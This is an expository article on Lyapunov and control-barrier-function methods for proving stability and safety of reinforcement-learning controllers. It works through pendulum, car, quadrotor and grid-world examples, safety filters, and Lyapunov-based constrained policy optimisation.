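# Certifying safety in reinforcement learning control with Lyapunov methods

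## Reinforcement learning, stability and Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs. The number is zero at one target state and positive everywhere else, so its fall can prove that the system settles at the target, or at least stays within bounds. Control engineers have long used such proofs for controllers they design by hand. Reinforcement learning instead produces controllers by trial and reward, usually as neural networks, and nobody can tell by reading a network's weights how a robot will behave in a situation absent from its training. Lyapunov methods for reinforcement learning aim to give learned controllers the same kind of proof.

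### States, actions and rewards

Take a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, and suppose the task is to balance it upright. The state of the pendulum consists of two numbers, the angle of the rod and the speed at which that angle is changing. The action is the torque that the motor applies. The dynamics are the physical law that fixes the next state, given the present state and the action. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the controller chooses an action in each state. Digital controllers act at regular intervals, so time can run in steps. With x for the state, u for the action, π for the policy and f for the dynamics, one step looks like this:

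uₜ = π(xₜ), xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Substituting the first equation into the second removes the action and leaves xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ), where g(x) = f(x, π(x)). This combination of pendulum and policy is called the closed loop, and stability proofs apply to it. Retraining the policy or hanging a heavier weight on the rod changes g, so the old proof may no longer hold. The equations also leave out chance. Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat the next state as a random draw, while control engineers write a fixed function plus a disturbance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to reinforcement learning's use of simulators and control engineering's use of physical machines.

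In reinforcement learning, each step also yields a reward, a number that the designer defines. For the pendulum it might be high near the upright position and slightly lower when the motor works hard. The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the total reward to expect from then on:

J(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over chance events, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least zero and less than one and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, but it also makes high value weaker evidence of stability. Actor-critic methods, a common family of algorithms, train two functions together. The critic estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with higher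 estimates. Training can take millions of simulated steps.

Training raises average reward, which can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one policy scores 100 from 999 out of 1,000 starting states but spins out of control from the last and scores 0, for a mean of 99.9. A second policy balances the pendulum from every start but uses more torque, and scores 99 each time. The first policy is better by average reward. Testing may not expose its failure either, since a tester who tries 100 of the starts at random will miss the bad one nine times in ten. A constrained Markov decision process caps the expected total of a separate harm score, but that is still an average. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the closed-loop guarantees for each family of methods and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics.

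### Stability, attraction and invariance

An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stays put, so that g(x) = x. With its motor off, the pendulum has two equilibria, hanging down and balanced upright, but the slightest nudge makes it fall from the upright one. The definition of stability makes this difference precise. With the target placed at zero, *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines it as stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any path starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. Asymptotic stability also requires paths that start close enough to converge to the target. Without friction, the hanging equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable, because the pendulum keeps swinging to the same height instead of settling at the bottom as it would with friction.

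Both definitions hold in some neighbourhood of the target, but that neighbourhood could be too small to be useful. The region of attraction is the full set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, gives the example of a single variable x that changes at the rate −x + x³. Between −1 and 1, the −x term is larger in magnitude and pulls x towards zero. Beyond those points, the x³ term is larger and drives x away, so the region of attraction is exactly the interval between them. Most robots also have a limited region of attraction, since a hard enough push will topple them, and the practical task is to certify a region large enough for the robot's work.

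An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. Trajectories in the set need not converge. For example, a frictionless pendulum never leaves the set of states with energy below a given level, but it never settles.

### The Lyapunov conditions

Checking these definitions directly would mean following infinitely many paths for an unlimited time. Lyapunov's method replaces that with a comparison between each state and the next. On some region around the target, find a continuous function V such that

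- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) at every state in the region except the target.

The last line is the decrease condition. If all three conditions hold, the target is asymptotically stable. If V is only guaranteed not to increase, the target is still stable, but proving convergence requires a further argument.

Suppose a system's state x halves at each step, and let V = x². Starting from 8, the state runs 8, 4, 2, 1 and V runs 64, 16, 4, 1. Each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value, because (x/2)² = x²/4. After ten steps, the state is about 0.008 and V is about 0.00006. The algebra shows that V shrinks this way from every start and at every future step, so no simulation is needed.

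Here V falls by a fixed fraction at each step. In general, the decreases could shrink so that V levels off above zero and the state never converges to the target. Bof and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. Suppose V levelled off at some positive value c. The state would then stay within a bounded band away from the target. Throughout that band, the one-step drop in V is positive and varies continuously, so it has a positive minimum. V would fall by at least that minimum at every step and pass below c after finitely many steps, a contradiction. So V must tend to zero, and the state must tend to the target, the only place where V is zero. This proof requires the closed loop to be continuous, which it may not be if the policy switches abruptly between actions. Many authors therefore require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), which directly implies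 that V tends to zero. In the halving example, κ is 3/4.

The decrease condition also yields invariant sets. A sublevel set contains all states where V lies below a chosen value ρ. If V starts below ρ and decreases at every step, the state stays in the sublevel set. In discrete time, however, researchers check the decrease condition over a limited region, often a box, and a single step can carry the state outside it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires that, from every state in the box with V below ρ, the next state lie in the box. The part of the sublevel set inside the box is then invariant, and if V decreases by a set fraction at each step, that part lies within the region of attraction.

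A contrived system shows why the extra requirement matters. Let V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), and let the system halve any state closer to zero than 0.8 and double any other. V falls at every step from every state except zero. Yet a state starting at 0.8 moves to 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 and so on without limit, because V decreases towards zero far from the target and so keeps falling as the state diverges. With the box from −1 to 1 and ρ = 0.45, the sublevel set inside the box is the interval between about −0.79 and 0.79. The system halves every state in this interval, and the proof holds for exactly those states. For claims about all states, the standard theorem requires V to grow without limit as the state moves away from the target, which excludes functions like this one.

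Mechanical energy is the classic candidate for V. For a pendulum with friction and no motor, Tedrake calculates that the energy, measured from the lowest point, changes at a rate of −b times the angular speed squared, where b is the friction coefficient. The energy therefore never rises, but the strict decrease condition fails because the energy is not falling at the instant the pendulum is at rest at the end of each swing. LaSalle's theorem does not require strict decrease. Under its conditions, the system converges to the largest invariant set on which V stays constant. A pendulum cannot remain at the end of a swing, so this set contains only the equilibria, and the hanging state is the only equilibrium below the energy of the upright position.

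*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the discrete-time conditions suit reinforcement learning because they can be evaluated from a recorded transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state. But each transition tests the inequality at only one state, and a proof has to show that it holds throughout the region, including at states that were never sampled.

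### Stability and safety

Stability concerns reaching a target, while safety concerns avoiding bad states along the way. Schoellig and colleagues define safety as keeping to the constraints over time, and stress that keeping to them at one instant is not enough. For example, a car heading for a wall at motorway speed has not yet crashed when it is one metre away, but it can no longer stop in time.

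Stability and safety can each hold without the other. If the halving system overshoots, so that the next state is −x/2, V = x² still drops to a quarter of its value at each step and every path still converges to zero. But a path from 8 goes first to −4, so it crashes into a wall at −3 on the way. Conversely, zero is unstable in a system that doubles its state but stops at 3 or −3, because a nudge of 0.1 grows until the state reaches 3 and stays there. The system is still safe if the walls are at 4 and −4, because the state never reaches them.

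A sublevel set can prove both properties if it contains only permitted states. In the overshooting system with a wall at −3, the set where x² is below 9 is invariant and excludes the wall, so every start between −3 and 3 converges without a crash. A start at 5 is also safe, since its path runs to −2.5 and then 1.25, but no sublevel set of this V certifies it, because any that contains 5 also contains states beyond the wall. Lyapunov certificates are sufficient but seldom necessary, so a state outside the certified set may be dangerous, or safe but unproved. Barrier functions mark the edge of the safe states directly and need no target. With either method, someone must first define the forbidden states in the model's variables. That is easy for a wall at −3 but much harder when the danger depends on what an object is or how a person will react.

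### The search for V

The method comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*. Lyapunov was interested in rotating masses of fluid, with astronomy in mind. His advance was to see that a stability proof can use any function that meets the conditions, not just the true physical energy. The work drew little attention for decades, until Cold War engineers applied it to aerospace guidance.

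For a linear system, whose next state is Ax for a fixed matrix A, we can look for a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀPx. We choose any positive definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx is positive whenever x is not zero) and solve AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. A positive definite solution P exists exactly when the system is asymptotically stable. In the halving example, A is 1/2, and choosing Q = 1 gives P = 4/3. The same V often works for a nonlinear system very near its target, where the dynamics are almost linear.

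The recipe fails further from the target. Theorems guarantee that a suitable V exists for broad classes of stable systems, but they are little help in finding it. In Bof and colleagues' version, V is the sum of the squared distances from the target over a number of future steps. Writing it down therefore requires knowing the future path from every starting point, which V was meant to make unnecessary. Vernade and colleagues write that there is "no general recipe for arbitrary systems".

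No algorithm can decide stability for every system whose equations are polynomials, even among systems with five variables. Korda (2026) proved this in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, answering a question the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976. The proof turns each input of a fixed computer program into a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program eventually halts on that input, so an algorithm for stability would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extended the result to convergence from every starting state, for systems with enough variables whose terms all have the same odd degree of three or more.

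For those systems, a program can still confirm stability by testing increasingly complicated certificates in order. It will stop if and only if the system is globally asymptotically stable. Otherwise it runs forever, and there is no general rule for when to give up, so a failed search for V does not prove instability. These theorems concern whole classes of continuous-time equations and do not rule out a proof for a particular robot.

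Searches for a Lyapunov function succeed fairly often on small problems. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) had a language model propose the terms of V and used numerical optimisation to find the coefficients. With five minutes per system, the method found acceptable candidates for 54% of 600 generated systems with at most five equations, and for 84% of 109 systems from the control literature. The best competing method found them for 29% and 62%. Acceptance rested partly on numerical screening, so an accepted candidate is not always proved to be a Lyapunov function.

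Even when V is correct, its guarantee depends on how accurately the equations describe the system. In Tedrake's example, where x changes at the rate −x + x³, the function V = x²/2 certifies every starting point between −1 and 1. If the coefficient of x³ could be anywhere between 3/4 and 3/2, the same V certifies only starting points within about 0.82 of zero.

The evidence offered for learned controllers includes theorems, computer checks, statistical bounds, simulations, robot trials and studies with human participants. Assessing each requires knowing which system it concerns, which states it covers and which assumptions it needs. A theorem can cover every state in a region if the equations accurately describe the machine, whereas a robot trial needs no equations but covers only the states the robot visited.

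## Proofs by restricting the learner's actions

A stability proof normally applies to one closed loop, but training changes the closed loop thousands of times. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by restricting the learner's actions instead of proving anything about its policy. An engineer chooses a Lyapunov function L by hand and designs a small set of actions that all lower it. The learner can choose freely among them. Each action is a simple controller that runs the machine for a fixed period, such as one second, so the learner only decides which controller to run next.

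### The descent theorem and its stochastic version

Let T be the target set, let L be positive outside T, and fix a number Δ > 0. Suppose that from every state s outside T, every allowed action leads either into T or to a state s′ with L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ. Then, by the descent theorem, a system that starts at s enters T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up.

Suppose L starts at 2.4 and Δ is 0.1. If the system were still outside T after 24 steps, L would have fallen by at least 24 × 0.1 = 2.4, to zero or below. But L is positive outside T, so the system must reach T within 24 steps. The general proof replaces 24 with k, which is L(s)/Δ rounded up, and uses the fact that L(s) − kΔ ≤ 0. Until the system reaches T, it stays in the sublevel set where it started, which guarantees safety if that set contains no dangerous states.

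Perkins and Barto treat the learner as a black box, so the argument does not depend on how it picks its actions. The learner could explore at random, follow a half-trained network or run an algorithm that never converges, and the limit of 24 steps would still hold. This is possible because, with the fixed drop Δ, the proof does not need the closed loop to be continuous.

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee that L decreases. The stochastic theorem therefore assumes that L never exceeds some number U outside T, and that on every step the learner has a probability of at least q of choosing a good action. A step succeeds if it enters T or lowers L by Δ, and a good action succeeds with probability at least p. The system then reaches T with probability 1. Let n be U/Δ, rounded up. From any state, n successful steps in a row are enough to reach T, and in any block of n steps,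 all n succeed with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. The probability that m blocks in a row all fail is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

An event that happens with probability 1 can still take a very long time to occur. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) had already compared designs in which a trusted controller, which always lowers L by Δ, takes over from the learner at random. Suppose it takes over on half the steps and n is 24. If the learner may never raise L, 24 takeovers in total are enough, which takes 48 steps on average. If the learner may raise L, the worst case requires 24 takeovers in a row, which takes about 34 million steps on average.

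### Swinging up a pendulum

Perkins and Barto tested the method on a simulated pendulum without friction. With θ for the angle from upright, u for the motor's torque and suitable units, the angular acceleration is sin θ + u. With ω for the angular velocity, the mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω²

The pendulum's energy E is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. Its rate of change is −ω sin θ + ω(sin θ + u), which simplifies to uω. Gravity cancels out, so torque in the direction of motion always adds energy. The torque limit was 0.225, less than a quarter of gravity's maximum torque, so the motor could not lift the rod directly and had to build up energy over several swings. The Lyapunov function was L = 2 − E, and the target was any state with E = 2, from which the pendulum coasts up towards the upright position with the motor off.

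The theorem requires a minimum gain on every step, but the rate uω is zero whenever the rod is at rest. If the motor pushes with full torque in the direction of motion, the rod can linger at low speed near positions where the motor and gravity balance, because it hardly accelerates there. The modified rule halves the torque near those positions, so the rod never lingers at low speed and gains at least a fixed amount of energy every second from any state. The learner's two actions were this rule at full strength and at half strength.

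Three other learners had less help. All four had to bring the pendulum almost to rest near upright as fast as possible, with a cut-off at 900 seconds. Each trained in 25 independent runs of 20,000 trials, taking a random action on a tenth of the steps, and was tested without random actions after each training trial.

| Actions available | Success in first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
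|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-adding rules | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-adding rules and constant torques | 96.0% | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller, without the energy target | 50.4% | 18.7 s | Timed out |

Only the learner restricted to energy-adding rules reached the target in every trial. Another learner could also choose constant torques. During training, random exploration always gave this learner some chance of adding energy, so the stochastic theorem applied, and its longest training trial took 80.9 seconds. The tests had no exploration, so the guarantee no longer held. For example, a policy that keeps choosing constant torque in one direction can send the pendulum round a cycle that never reaches the target energy.

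The restricted learner also ended up slower, taking 21.0 seconds against 19.8 and 19.5. Energy builds slowly at the end of each swing, when ω is small. Pushing against the motion there to turn the rod round early is faster overall, but it briefly lowers E, so the descent rule forbids it. The restricted learner was still faster than the full-strength rule used alone, which took 24.8 seconds.

The benefit was larger on a simulated arm with three joints. Some of the arm's controllers did not always lower L, so Perkins and Barto added a check to each one that switched to a trusted controller whenever L was not falling fast enough. By the end of training, the restricted learner's average cost was 320, about 13% above the unrestricted learner's 284. But over the whole experiment, the highest cost in a single test was 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it. In a third task, keeping a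 randomly disturbed pendulum near upright, the learner with energy-based controllers did much better early in training than the one using plain torques, and about as well by the end.

### From descent rules to safety filters

The check on the arm's controllers is an early form of safety filter. Modern filters handle a continuous range of actions and use two kinds of function.

A control Lyapunov function is a function V such that, at every state except the target, some available action makes V decrease. This property depends on the actions available to the machine, not on the policy that chooses among them. The theory is simplest when the state x changes at a rate a(x) + b(x)u, where the action u enters linearly. For these systems, Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that a differentiable control Lyapunov function exists exactly when some sufficiently regular controller stabilises the system. Requiring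 such a function therefore excludes no system that such a controller could stabilise. Artstein's proof did not construct the controller, but in 1989 Eduardo Sontag gave a formula that computes one from V and its derivatives.

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Forbidding h ever to fall would keep the system safe, but a car under that rule could never move closer to a wall, however far away it was. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a looser condition on ḣ, the rate of change of h:

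ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h can fall quickly, but at the edge it cannot fall at all. If α(h) = kh for a positive constant k, then h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−kt), so it never reaches zero if it starts positive.

When the action enters the dynamics linearly, it enters ḣ linearly too. A safety filter can then take the policy's proposed action and solve a small optimisation problem at each step:

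minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h) and the actuator limits

The filter solves a quadratic program, which a computer can do fast enough for use inside a control loop. Researchers have adapted the filter to keep expected harm within a budget, which limits the average harm across runs but not the harm in any single run.

Consider a car driving towards a wall. Let d be its distance in metres, v its speed and u its acceleration, and suppose the brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². The distance d cannot serve as h in this filter, because its rate of change is −v, which the present acceleration does not affect. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

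h = d − v²/10

Its rate of change is −v − vu/5. With k = 0.5, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 2.5h/v − 5. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s². The filter responds as follows:

| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 m | 4 | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
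| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so the program always has a solution and the car never hits the wall.

### When no action satisfies every condition

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². When the car is 14 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the filter requires a deceleration of 4 m/s², so no available action satisfies the condition. The software needs another rule for this case, and the safety theorem no longer applies. Even with full braking, the obvious choice, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 4 m/s.

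*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can rule out such conflicts in advance for linear systems with linear safety limits. The tests check whether the filter's program has a solution throughout a region, and they identify conflicts that no tuning of the barrier condition can remove. One worked example is a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the controller sets directly, like the car here.

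Safety can also conflict with the task. In the cruise-control example of Ames and colleagues, the driver sets a speed higher than that of the car in front. A control Lyapunov function moves the car towards the set speed, while a barrier function maintains the gap. The program always enforces the barrier condition but can violate the Lyapunov condition at a penalty. The car then follows at a safe distance and never reaches the set speed. The proof of convergence does not hold while the Lyapunov condition is violated.

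Adding a filter can stop a controller from reaching its target, even if the controller works well alone. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts from controllers that reach the target from every state and characterises the unwanted resting points, repeating cycles and unbounded paths that a filter can introduce. For instance, a robot driving straight at a target behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar and stay there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists both deadlock and optimisation programs without solutions among the open problems for barrier methods.

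### Extending a small Lyapunov proof

The car's barrier function came from a formula for stopping distance. A flying robot has no formula that simple, and methods that compute the safe set on a grid need exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids the grid by proving safety in a small region and extending it through simulation.

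The small region surrounds an equilibrium, such as a quadrotor's hover. The dynamics there are almost linear, so standard methods give a stabilising linear controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function V. Yun and colleagues choose a sublevel set of V small enough that V decreases throughout it, all its states are safe, and the controller stays within the actuator limits. This set is invariant under the linear controller, which serves as the final fallback.

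Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to bring the system into the small set quickly and safely from further away. Nobody has to verify this policy, because the software simulates it forward for a fixed time at each control step (two seconds for the quadrotor). A state counts as certified if the simulated path reaches the small set without leaving the safe states. The filter changes the task policy's proposed action only as much as needed to keep a safe backup path available. The backup policy's own action always satisfies the filter's conditions, so the filter's optimization problem always has a solution.

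The resulting theorem covers any task policy, trained or untrained, that starts from a certified state. Like the descent theorem, it doesn't depend on how the learner works, but unlike that theorem, it proves only that the system stays safe, so the task policy may never complete its task. It requires an exact model without random disturbances, and controls that update fast enough to keep the system safe between steps.

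The largest test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres without crossing a ceiling at 3 metres. Over ten training runs with 1,000 test flights each, it never crossed the ceiling. Four methods that only penalised or limited violations were safe in 47.3% to 99.9% of flights. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained policy, no flight was safe, so the policy had not learned to avoid the ceiling by itself.

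Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Ten variables is a lot for a method with this kind of proof, but other researchers have used barrier conditions to train humanoid robots, which have several times as many. The method has yet to run on a physical robot.

### What the restriction costs

Perkins and Barto acknowledge that their restriction may exclude acceptable policies with lower costs, as it did with the pendulum. They argue that, where a Lyapunov function is available, the guarantees and the ability to solve new kinds of problem should outweigh this loss. The arm experiment supports them if rare failures do serious harm, since the restricted learner's average cost was 13% higher but its worst-case cost was about 100 times lower. If failures do little harm, the unrestricted learner may be the better choice.

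When safety is the only requirement, this loss of reward is avoidable in principle. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained. Such a filter makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged, so the best filtered policy earns exactly as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem concerns the result of successful training, and it assumes that a perfect filter exists and that training starts from safe states.

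Real filters are usually stricter than this because the largest safe set is hard to compute, and the extra strictness can hurt performance. In the quadrotor results, the position error was 1.34 metres with a hand-designed backup policy. It fell to 0.59 metres with a learned backup policy, which could recover from more states and so let the filter intervene less. A conventional barrier filter was just as safe but had an error of 3.71 metres.

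The descent rule is stricter still. It excludes pushing against a pendulum's motion, although that is not dangerous, because guaranteeing arrival within a fixed number of steps requires progress on every step. A designer who needs only safety can use a looser filter without that guarantee.

The other drawback is that someone must supply L and a model of the machine. Perkins and colleagues reply that engineers already know suitable functions for many practical problems. The need for a model is more awkward because, as Perkins and Barto note, anyone with an accurate model can train in simulation, where failures do no harm, so a guarantee that covers training is worth less. They think the guarantee is more useful when a learner must adapt to a machine whose exact properties are unknown. They conjecture that the method would also work in this case if one function were a control Lyapunov function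 for every machine in the relevant class.

Yun and colleagues defend their reliance on a model by arguing that formal guarantees are generally impossible without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. They leave uncertain dynamics and perception-based constraints to future work, though other researchers have begun to build filters from images and language.

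## Proofs that expected harm stays within a budget

The barrier filters of the previous section keep a system out of forbidden states altogether, but some tasks can tolerate a little harm. A mobile robot, for example, may brush against a wall as long as the contacts are few and gentle. For such tasks, a designer can set a budget for harm and ask for a proof that the policy stays within it on average. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) showed how to build this proof from a Lyapunov function that is computed by an algorithm rather than designed by hand.

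### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) scores each step twice, once for the task and once for harm. Suppose a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. Each move costs 1, and each step spent on an obstacle does harm of 1. With d(x) for the harm done in state x, a policy π that starts from x₀ has the expected total harm

D(π) = E[d(x₀) + d(x₁) + d(x₂) + …]

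where the sum runs to the end of the episode. The policy is feasible if D(π) ≤ d₀, where d₀ is the budget. The aim is to find the feasible policy with the lowest expected task cost.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the grid is small, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The unknowns are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state, and total cost and total harm are weighted sums of these numbers. A 25 by 25 grid with four moves already has 2,500 unknowns, and Chow and colleagues knew of no way to extend the method to unknown dynamics.

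The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ ≥ 0 on harm and minimises

C(π) + λ(D(π) − d₀)

where C(π) is the expected task cost. At λ = 10, the robot will make a detour of 8 extra moves to avoid an obstacle, but not a detour of 12. The algorithm raises the price while average harm is over budget and lowers it while harm is under budget. At best the price settles at the right value by the end of training. Until then it may be too low, and the policy may exceed the budget, which matters if a physical robot has to run half-trained policies to collect data.

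### A Lyapunov function for the budget

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that is already feasible, such as the one that does the least harm. They define L(x) as the baseline's expected future harm from state x, plus an allowance ε ≥ 0 for every step still to come:

L(x) = E[(d(x₀) + ε) + (d(x₁) + ε) + …], starting at x₀ = x and following the baseline

L is zero once the episode has ended, and the allowance must be small enough that L(x₀) ≤ d₀ at the real starting state. A new policy must then satisfy a one-step condition at every state x:

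d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

Here x′ is the next state under the new policy. The condition requires L to fall, on average, by at least the harm done in the current state. Summing these inequalities over an episode cancels every intermediate value of L. The final value of L is zero, so the expected total harm is at most L(x₀). Since L(x₀) ≤ d₀, the new policy is feasible.

Like the descent theorem of Perkins and Barto, this result covers any policy that obeys the rule, however the learner found it. It is weaker in that L has to fall only on average and may rise in a particular run. Unlike the Lyapunov functions used for stability, L can be zero at many states, and it is used to prove a bound on harm rather than convergence to a target.

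The allowance determines how far the new policy can depart from the baseline. Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline's expected harm is 2 and its episodes last 30 steps on average. The unused budget is 3, and spreading it evenly gives

ε = (5 − 2)/30 = 0.1

As a check, L(x₀) = 2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5. If the baseline's move from a state with no obstacle leads to an average L of 3.0, then L at that state is 3.1, and the new policy may choose any move that leads to an average L of 3.1 or less. A shortcut that leads to an average L of 3.5 is too risky to take every time, but the policy can take it with probability 0.2 and make the baseline's move otherwise, since 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.1.

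The allowance can also vary from state to state. A larger allowance admits more policies, so Chow and colleagues use linear programming to maximise the sum of ε(x) over all states while keeping L(x₀) within the budget. An allowance at state x uses up budget in proportion to how often the baseline visits x, so the optimum puts the whole allowance on the least-visited state. If the baseline reaches that state once in 100 episodes, its allowance is 3/0.01 = 300, and every other state gets zero. This solution is valid but leaves the learner little freedom at the states it usually visits. The neural-network versions of the method use the constant allowance instead.

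### Safe policy iteration

Safe policy iteration repeats this construction. Each round computes L for the current policy, then chooses action probabilities at each state that minimise expected task cost subject to the one-step condition. The resulting policy becomes the baseline for the next round. Suppose the first round produces a policy with expected harm of 4.4 and episodes of 20 steps. The unused budget is now 0.6, so the constant allowance falls to 0.6/20 = 0.03 per step.

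Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, every later one is too. They also prove that the expected task cost never rises at any state from one round to the next. The current policy always satisfies its own one-step condition, so the best policy that satisfies the condition is at least as good. Adding small terms that give each optimisation problem a unique solution makes the sequence of policies converge.

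It may converge to a policy that is safe but not the best. The optimality theorem assumes that the baseline is already close to the optimal policy, measured by how much probability one would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. With a limit of 200 steps, harm of at most 1 per step and an unused budget of 3, the assumption allows a difference of at most

3/(2 × 200²) ≈ 0.00004

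at every state. Two policies that each pick a single action per state, and disagree at one state, differ there by 1. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may find the optimum without it. Checking it is also hard, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, because the optimal policy is unknown.

### Grid-world tests

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 by 25 grid, with a budget of 5 and at most 200 moves. One move in 20 went in a random direction. They varied the share of obstacles from zero to a half and averaged each result over 20 trials. In the first tests, the algorithms knew the transition probabilities and started from the policy that did the least harm.

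Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. A related algorithm, safe value iteration, also stayed within the budget, but its performance fell as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget at high densities.

Four surrogate algorithms, which replace the budget with a stricter condition that is easier to handle, were always safe but barely improved on the starting policy. One type of surrogate limits the expected harm of each step to 5/200 = 0.025. A deliberate step onto an obstacle has an expected harm of about 0.95, so the robot could take such a step less than 3% of the time, although the budget allows five obstacles. The Lyapunov method lets the robot save its budget for the obstacles worth crossing.

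On a larger 60-by-60 grid, exact linear programming took over 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds, with about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each.

In the second set of tests, neural networks learned from experience, given either the robot's position or an image of the map. Once the Lyapunov-based learners had found a safe policy, all their later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian learners often earned less reward and broke the limit more often during training. These runs began from random policies, so the theorem did not cover the period before the first safe policy. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, object that many complex tasks have no known feasible policy to start from. Their learner uses several networks to estimate the probability of breaking the constraint, then picks the action with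 the lowest estimate. It doesn't need a feasible start, but it relies on a statistical estimate instead of the theorem's premise.

### Continuous actions

A grid robot chooses among four moves, but most robots choose speeds or torques from a continuous range. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, adapted the method to this case. They discount future harm by a factor γ per step, so the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of the mean episode length. The constant allowance becomes

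ε = (1 − γ)(d₀ − baseline harm)

With γ = 0.99 and an unused budget of 3, ε is 0.03.

Let Q(x, a) be the expected discounted harm of taking action a in state x and following the baseline afterwards. If the baseline's action is a_B, the one-step condition becomes

Q(x, a) ≤ Q(x, a_B) + ε

The first version of the method projects the policy's parameters, the weights of its network. It approximates the change in Q as a linear function of the change in the weights, which gives one linear inequality for each state. Because a continuous space has infinitely many states, Chow and colleagues replace these inequalities with a single one averaged over sampled states. Each update then minimises task cost while satisfying this inequality and staying close to the old policy. With the constant allowance, the inequality is the same as the one Joshua Achiam and colleagues used in 2017 in constrained policy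 optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm for CMDPs.

The second version leaves the weights alone and corrects each action. Let g be the gradient of Q with respect to the action, measured at a_B. The corrected action is the solution of

minimise |a − a_proposed|² subject to g · (a − a_B) ≤ ε

If the proposed action meets the condition, it stays as it is. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs straight against g. So a = a_proposed − λg for some λ > 0. Substituting this into g · (a − a_B) = ε gives

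λ = (g · (a_proposed − a_B) − ε)/|g|²

and λ is zero whenever this formula would make it negative. The published proposition has a plus sign in front of λg, which must be a slip, because it would push the action further over the limit.

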